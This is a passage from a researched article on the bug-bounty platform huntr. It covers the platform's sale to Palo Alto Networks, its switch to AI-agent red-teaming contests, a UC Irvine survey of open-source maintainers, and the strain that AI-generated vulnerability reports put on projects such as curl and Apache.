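Palo Alto Networks (2025), one of the largest security companies, announced on 28 April 2025 that it had agreed to buy Protect AI. It completed the purchase on 22 July and gave Swanson a senior product job on Prisma AIRS, its range of tools for securing AI. It did not mention huntr, Nygate or a price in the July announcement. Zacks' *PANW's AI Threat Defense Expands*, an article on an investment site, gives a price of $700 million without citing a source. That figure would cover all of Protect AI, of which huntr was probably a small part.

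In 2026 huntr replaced most of its bounties with contests. Huntr's *Stop Writing Reports, Start Breaking AI* set the launch for 12 June. Each contest puts an AI agent, a model that can use software tools to carry out tasks, in a closed test environment. The agent might act as a stockbroker's assistant or sort patients at a clinic. Contestants try to make it break its rules, and huntr's software checks whether they have succeeded. Huntr awards cash prizes based on the leaderboard standings when time runs out.

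In its notes on the change, huntr said it mainly wanted to spare open-source maintainers the work of checking reports and to pay researchers faster. It also complained of duplicate reports and arguments over severity scores, problems users had been raising since at least 2022. Contests avoid these problems because huntr owns the target and can decide what counts as a success, but they don't produce fixes for open-source projects. The results go to Palo Alto Networks, and huntr said it would help strengthen the defences in Prisma AIRS.

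The ownership rules fit that purpose. Under Huntr's *Participation Terms*, contestants give Palo Alto Networks permanent rights to their findings, including the right to build them into products. Only the company may share the findings with others. Contestants may use their own work for non-commercial research and teaching, although teaching a finding would seem to require disclosing it.

Huntr stopped accepting reports about open-source software on 30 June 2026 and said it would lock the queue on 31 July. It promised to do its best with the reports already waiting. Any that were left would stay private, with no further processing and no bounty. Huntr told maintainers that this would "protect your project". Keeping the reports private does hide the details from attackers, but a real flaw could go without a fix or a public warning if its maintainer had not read the report. Huntr promised access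 only until 30 August and advised people to save their data before then. Its earlier terms had stopped researchers from taking reports elsewhere without permission, and it did not say whether they could now do so with abandoned ones.

The model-file programme stayed open. Huntr plans to turn it into contests eventually, but has promised to process every pending report first, which it did not do for the open-source reports. It didn't explain the difference, but one likely reason is that Palo Alto Networks can use model-file findings directly in its scanner, whereas a flaw in an open-source tool mostly concerns the people who run it.

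AI-written reports probably contributed to the closure too, though huntr did not mention them. Bounties depend on reports being harder to write than to check, and by 2026 that was often no longer true. Hale (2026) reported in July, in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, that GitHub had split its bounty programme into public and private schemes because of such reports. Google paused part of its open-source programme for the same reason in the autumn, according to Arntz (2026) in *Google pauses open source bug bounty program after rise in AI submissions*. The Apache Software Foundation, which looks after hundreds of open-source projects, also stopped accepting reports through huntr.

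There is little evidence of how the contests have gone, and Huntr doesn't appear to have published figures for entrants or total prizes. In June 2026, its front page, *Hack the AI. Secure the Bag*, named two organisations that trust it, Hugging Face and Palo Alto Networks, which owns Huntr.

Nygate's last documented job is at Palo Alto Networks. The company's staff profile, *Get to know Adam Nygate*, online in June 2026, describes him as a Principal Product Manager focusing on threat research and lists no articles by him. The title sounds more junior than his old one, but large companies have more layers of management than start-ups, so the job itself may not be more junior. Huntr's staff signed the announcement of the contests as "The Huntr Team", and Nygate's part in the decision is unknown.

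## What open-source maintainers said about huntr

Most accounts of huntr come from people who built, bought or advertised it. The main independent evidence is a study by Ayala and two colleagues at the University of California, Irvine. In early 2024, a few months after huntr dropped projects outside AI, they questioned maintainers who had received huntr's reports. Many of these maintainers were therefore probably describing a service they had just lost.

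### Two surveys and 17 interviews

Between January and March 2024, 51 maintainers listed, in their own words, the benefits and challenges of reviewing bug bounty reports, and named the platform features they found helpful or wanted. All of them had confirmed a flaw reported through huntr since July 2021. Thirty-six had worked in the industry for more than ten years, 38 had no security background, and 29 worked on projects without sponsorship or public funding.

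The researchers sorted the answers into 40 items. Between February and May, 90 maintainers rated each item's importance on a five-point scale. About a fifth of them had also taken the first survey. Over the same months, the researchers interviewed 17 people from the first survey for an average of 53 minutes.

Better security was the benefit that most people listed (33 of 51), and low-quality or spam reports were the most common complaint (22 of 51). The ratings put both further down, as this selection from Ayala and colleagues shows:

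| | Listed by (of 51) | Score in the ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Benefits** | | |
| Private disclosure | 4 | 0.155 |
| More people looking at the code | 13 | 0.142 |
| Better security | 33 | 0.124 |
| Bounties that somebody else pays | 9 | 0.070 |
| **Challenges** | | |
| Hunters' focus on money or CVEs | 12 | 0.141 |
| Pressure to review quickly | 12 | 0.113 |
| Overstated severity | 9 | 0.096 |
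| Low-quality or spam reports | 22 | 0.094 |
| Lack of communication | 6 | 0.038 |

The scores come from a statistical model that estimates how often people would rate one item above another. The benefit scores add up to 1, and so do the challenge scores, so it only makes sense to compare scores within each group. Dividing one item's score by the sum of two items' scores gives the chance that a maintainer rates the first item above the second. For hunters' motives against spam, that is 0.141 / (0.141 + 0.094) = 0.6, or a 60% chance that a maintainer rates hunters' motives as the bigger problem. This is close to an even split, and with only 90 people, the order of items with similar scores could easily have come out differently.

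Only four maintainers thought to list private disclosure, yet it was rated highest. Maintainers may take it for granted until someone discloses a flaw publicly, and three of the 17 interviewees had seen a flaw published without their approval. All the huntr reports in the study date from after spring 2021, when huntr began keeping reports private until the maintainer had dealt with them, so the maintainers were judging huntr after that improvement.

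The interviews give some support to the founders' argument that much open-source code goes unread. Nine interviewees said that outsiders found flaws the maintainers could not have found alone, and three mentioned old flaws, some of which had been in the code for ten years. One said that the reports had "tightened up some areas of the code" that nobody had spent much time auditing. But six had also received reports about trivial matters, and another maintainer found one flaw so hard to fix that they removed the feature.

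The sample is probably biased in huntr's favour. Everyone in the first survey had confirmed at least one report, which excludes projects that ignored huntr or rejected everything it sent. The researchers drew on 558 projects for that survey and got 51 answers, and maintainers who were fed up with bug bounties may have been less willing to respond. For the ratings, the researchers also approached 509 projects that had used other programmes, such as HackerOne. The scores therefore describe bug bounties for open-source software in general, with huntr making up the largest share.

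### Other people's money

Many of these projects could not have paid for bounties themselves, but maintainers ranked third-party payment only seventh of ten benefits. Four interviewees valued such payment because it made hunters care more. One said it was nice "when companies give back to the community". Another complained that hunters "snoop around for a bounty in a way that they weren't before", and worried that people would now expect payment even for flaws they reported by email.

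Ten of the 17 maintainers blamed low-quality reports on hunters who wanted money or CVEs. Eleven had received reports that overstated a flaw's severity, and seven had received reports of attacks that required administrator rights. One said that people "would just check off all the maximums", hoping for a bigger bounty or a CVE. huntr's score for the node-fetch flaw looks a lot like this, with the highest rating for all three kinds of damage, although the flaw was real.

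Most of the 17 maintainers interviewed were unfamiliar with the CVE process, although 14 had handled reports that led to a CVE (Ayala and colleagues give the number unfamiliar as 11 in one place and 12 in another). Two thought that only the hunter decided whether a flaw should get a CVE, and another had not realised that maintainers could "have a say". One called CVEs a "very weird incentive" and cared only about getting the problem solved. Seven considered help with creating CVEs essential, but it ranked second to last among the helpful features.

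huntr bears some responsibility for the hunters' interest in CVEs, since it advertised them as a reward. A hunter who wanted to be credited on a CVE could get there with a minor flaw as well as with a serious one.

*Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues, 2023) found that hunters' worst challenge was communication problems, such as unanswered reports and disputes. Maintainers ranked lack of communication last. The difference makes sense because hunters are usually the ones waiting for an answer, and on huntr their pay depended on getting one.

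According to the ratings, maintainers most wanted a way to call in security experts or other maintainers to review a report. The terms of service at huntr allowed its own staff to validate reports but left the job mainly to the maintainer. Protect AI later promised help from its security staff, but only to the AI projects that huntr kept.

### Apache stops accepting huntr's reports

In early 2024, 13 of the 17 interviewees were hopeful that large language models would help with bug bounties. About two years later, the Apache Software Foundation cited AI-written reports as one of its reasons for refusing anything that came through huntr.

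The Apache Software Foundation announced this in *huntr.com discontinued*, an undated notice that was online by June 2026. huntr had been offering bounties on some Apache projects, but the researchers who reported through it did not follow Apache's procedure. Apache had made no promises about these reports and looked at them occasionally "as a courtesy". Then "the volume exploded and the quality imploded", which Apache thought might be because other bounties had closed or AI tools had spread. huntr also had no good interface for Apache's software to manage the reports, so people had to do it by hand. Apache had few people to spare, since volunteers handle the vulnerability reports for its more than 350 projects with help from one administrator hired in 2022, according to The Stack.

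AI can't be the whole explanation. Apache wrote that most reports sent through its own channel also involved AI, and it kept accepting those, but it found the ones from huntr "especially 'sloppy'". It gave no figures to show how large the difference was. The most likely cause is money, because huntr paid bounties and Apache pays none. Apache invited researchers who did not care about the bounty to check their reports against the project's rules and resubmit them through the official channel. huntr's 2024 terms required its permission for this, so anyone who accepted the invitation may have broken them.

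Apache also wrote that it had told huntr about the decision and "received no response". This is only Apache's account, and huntr may have answered after the notice went up. The silence is at odds with huntr's announcement of its contests that June, in which huntr said it mainly wanted to spare maintainers the work of checking reports. But Apache's notice has no date, so it isn't clear whether Apache's decision or huntr's came first, and there is no evidence that one led to the other.

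### What happened when curl stopped paying

curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had paid bounties since April 2019. It stopped on 31 January 2026, as its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). When he explained the decision in an email that month, the project had already received 20 reports in 2026. Seven had arrived within 16 hours, and none of those seven described a real vulnerability, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* (2026). Stenberg had already tried asking people to declare their use of AI, banning those who used it and shaming them in public. LWN, a news site about Linux, reported that people soon stopped admitting to it and that a banned user could simply open another account.

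In its closing notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, curl said that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems'". The maintainers in the Irvine study had put much the same complaint first in 2024, so the problem is older than the flood of AI-written reports. curl also said it would no longer help researchers get rewards from other sources, which would seem to rule out confirming reports for a platform like huntr.

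The junk reports then disappeared, but Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April curl was receiving about twice as many reports as in 2025, nearly all of them written with some help from AI. About 15–16% described real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024, before the worst of the junk.

The end of the bounty may not be the only reason for the change. Curl also moved its reporting to GitHub and then back to HackerOne on 1 March (Stenberg, in *curl security moves again*), and AI tools were getting better at finding flaws in the same months. Programmes that still paid were receiving many bad reports. Bugcrowd, a large bounty platform, saw submissions more than quadruple during three weeks in March, and most were false or poor, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. The software company Nextcloud paused its bounty in April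 for a similar reason. When Google paused part of its open-source programme in the autumn, it said that the "vast majority" of automated submissions were invalid, ITPro reported. This suggests that money attracts bad reports, though not only bad ones. HackerOne's chief executive said that the company had recently seen a rise in better AI-assisted submissions, according to Computing.

huntr's particular weakness was that it separated the people who offered the money from the people who checked the reports. curl could end its own bounty when the reports became unbearable. Apache could not end huntr's, so it had to refuse the reports instead, including any that were right. The arrangement had annoyed some maintainers even in 2024, before AI made reports so cheap to write.

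### More flaws than fixes

Better reports don't solve the problem, because somebody still has to fix the flaws. The clearest example is the Internet Bug Bounty, funded by software companies and run through HackerOne. It paid researchers only after a project had confirmed a flaw, fixed it and published the details, so junk reports earned nothing. It still stopped taking new submissions on 27 March 2026. HackerOne (2026) said this was because AI was finding flaws faster and in more places, and the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them had "substantively shifted".

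The fund gave 80% of each reward to the finder and 20% to the project. After 2021, huntr's split was almost the same, because it added a 25% bonus to the bounty, making the bonus a fifth of the total. That bonus went to whoever wrote the fix, not necessarily to the project. In 2020, huntr had spent its whole $25 on the fix. Pausing the fund also left some projects without bounties. The volunteers behind Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs on servers, wrote in *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* that they had no budget of their own for rewards but would keep accepting reports.

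curl had the same trouble with its improved reports. By late May it was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and Stenberg wrote that his wife had raised concerns about his working hours, in a post that Willison (2026), in *26th May 2026*, quotes. In October the project brought a release forward by a few weeks because of one serious flaw. The release was to fix 22 vulnerabilities in all, according to Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026).

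Palo Alto Networks, which by then owned huntr, added to the imbalance on a much larger scale. It built NOVA, a system of AI agents that reads a project's code, looks for flaws, writes a working attack for each and tests it in a clean environment. *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst* (Zou, 2026), written for the company, reports that NOVA found 14,090 vulnerabilities in 3,915 open-source projects in two months, and that only 85 matched flaws already in public sources. The total is almost nine times the number of CVEs that huntr.dev ever assigned. The comparison is a little unfair to huntr, because maintainers had usually confirmed the flaws reported there, whereas Palo Alto Networks relied on its own tests.

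The average is fewer than four flaws per project, but NOVA found 2,740 in 17 projects written in the programming language PHP, or about 160 each. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, put the unpaid work at two to eight hours per report in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). At that rate, the maintainers of one of these PHP projects would need between 320 and 1,300 hours to handle their share.

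NOVA also drafts a fix for each flaw, which should save some of that time, though a maintainer still has to check that the fix works and breaks nothing else. Zou wrote that the company was working with maintainers and with clearing houses that coordinate fixes, but did not say how many flaws had been fixed. Palo Alto Networks also sells a service that blocks attacks on newly found flaws before an official fix exists. Its customers can get protection while a volunteer is still working through the reports, much as Sightline's customers got early notice.

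Paying maintainers to look after their code would address the shortage more directly. In *Bug Bounties and FOSS*, Ellis and Bollampalli recommend investing in maintenance and adding a bounty "last, not first". They based this on interviews and data from the Internet Bug Bounty, not on huntr, but the advice applies well to huntr, which sent projects reports whether or not they had anyone to handle them.
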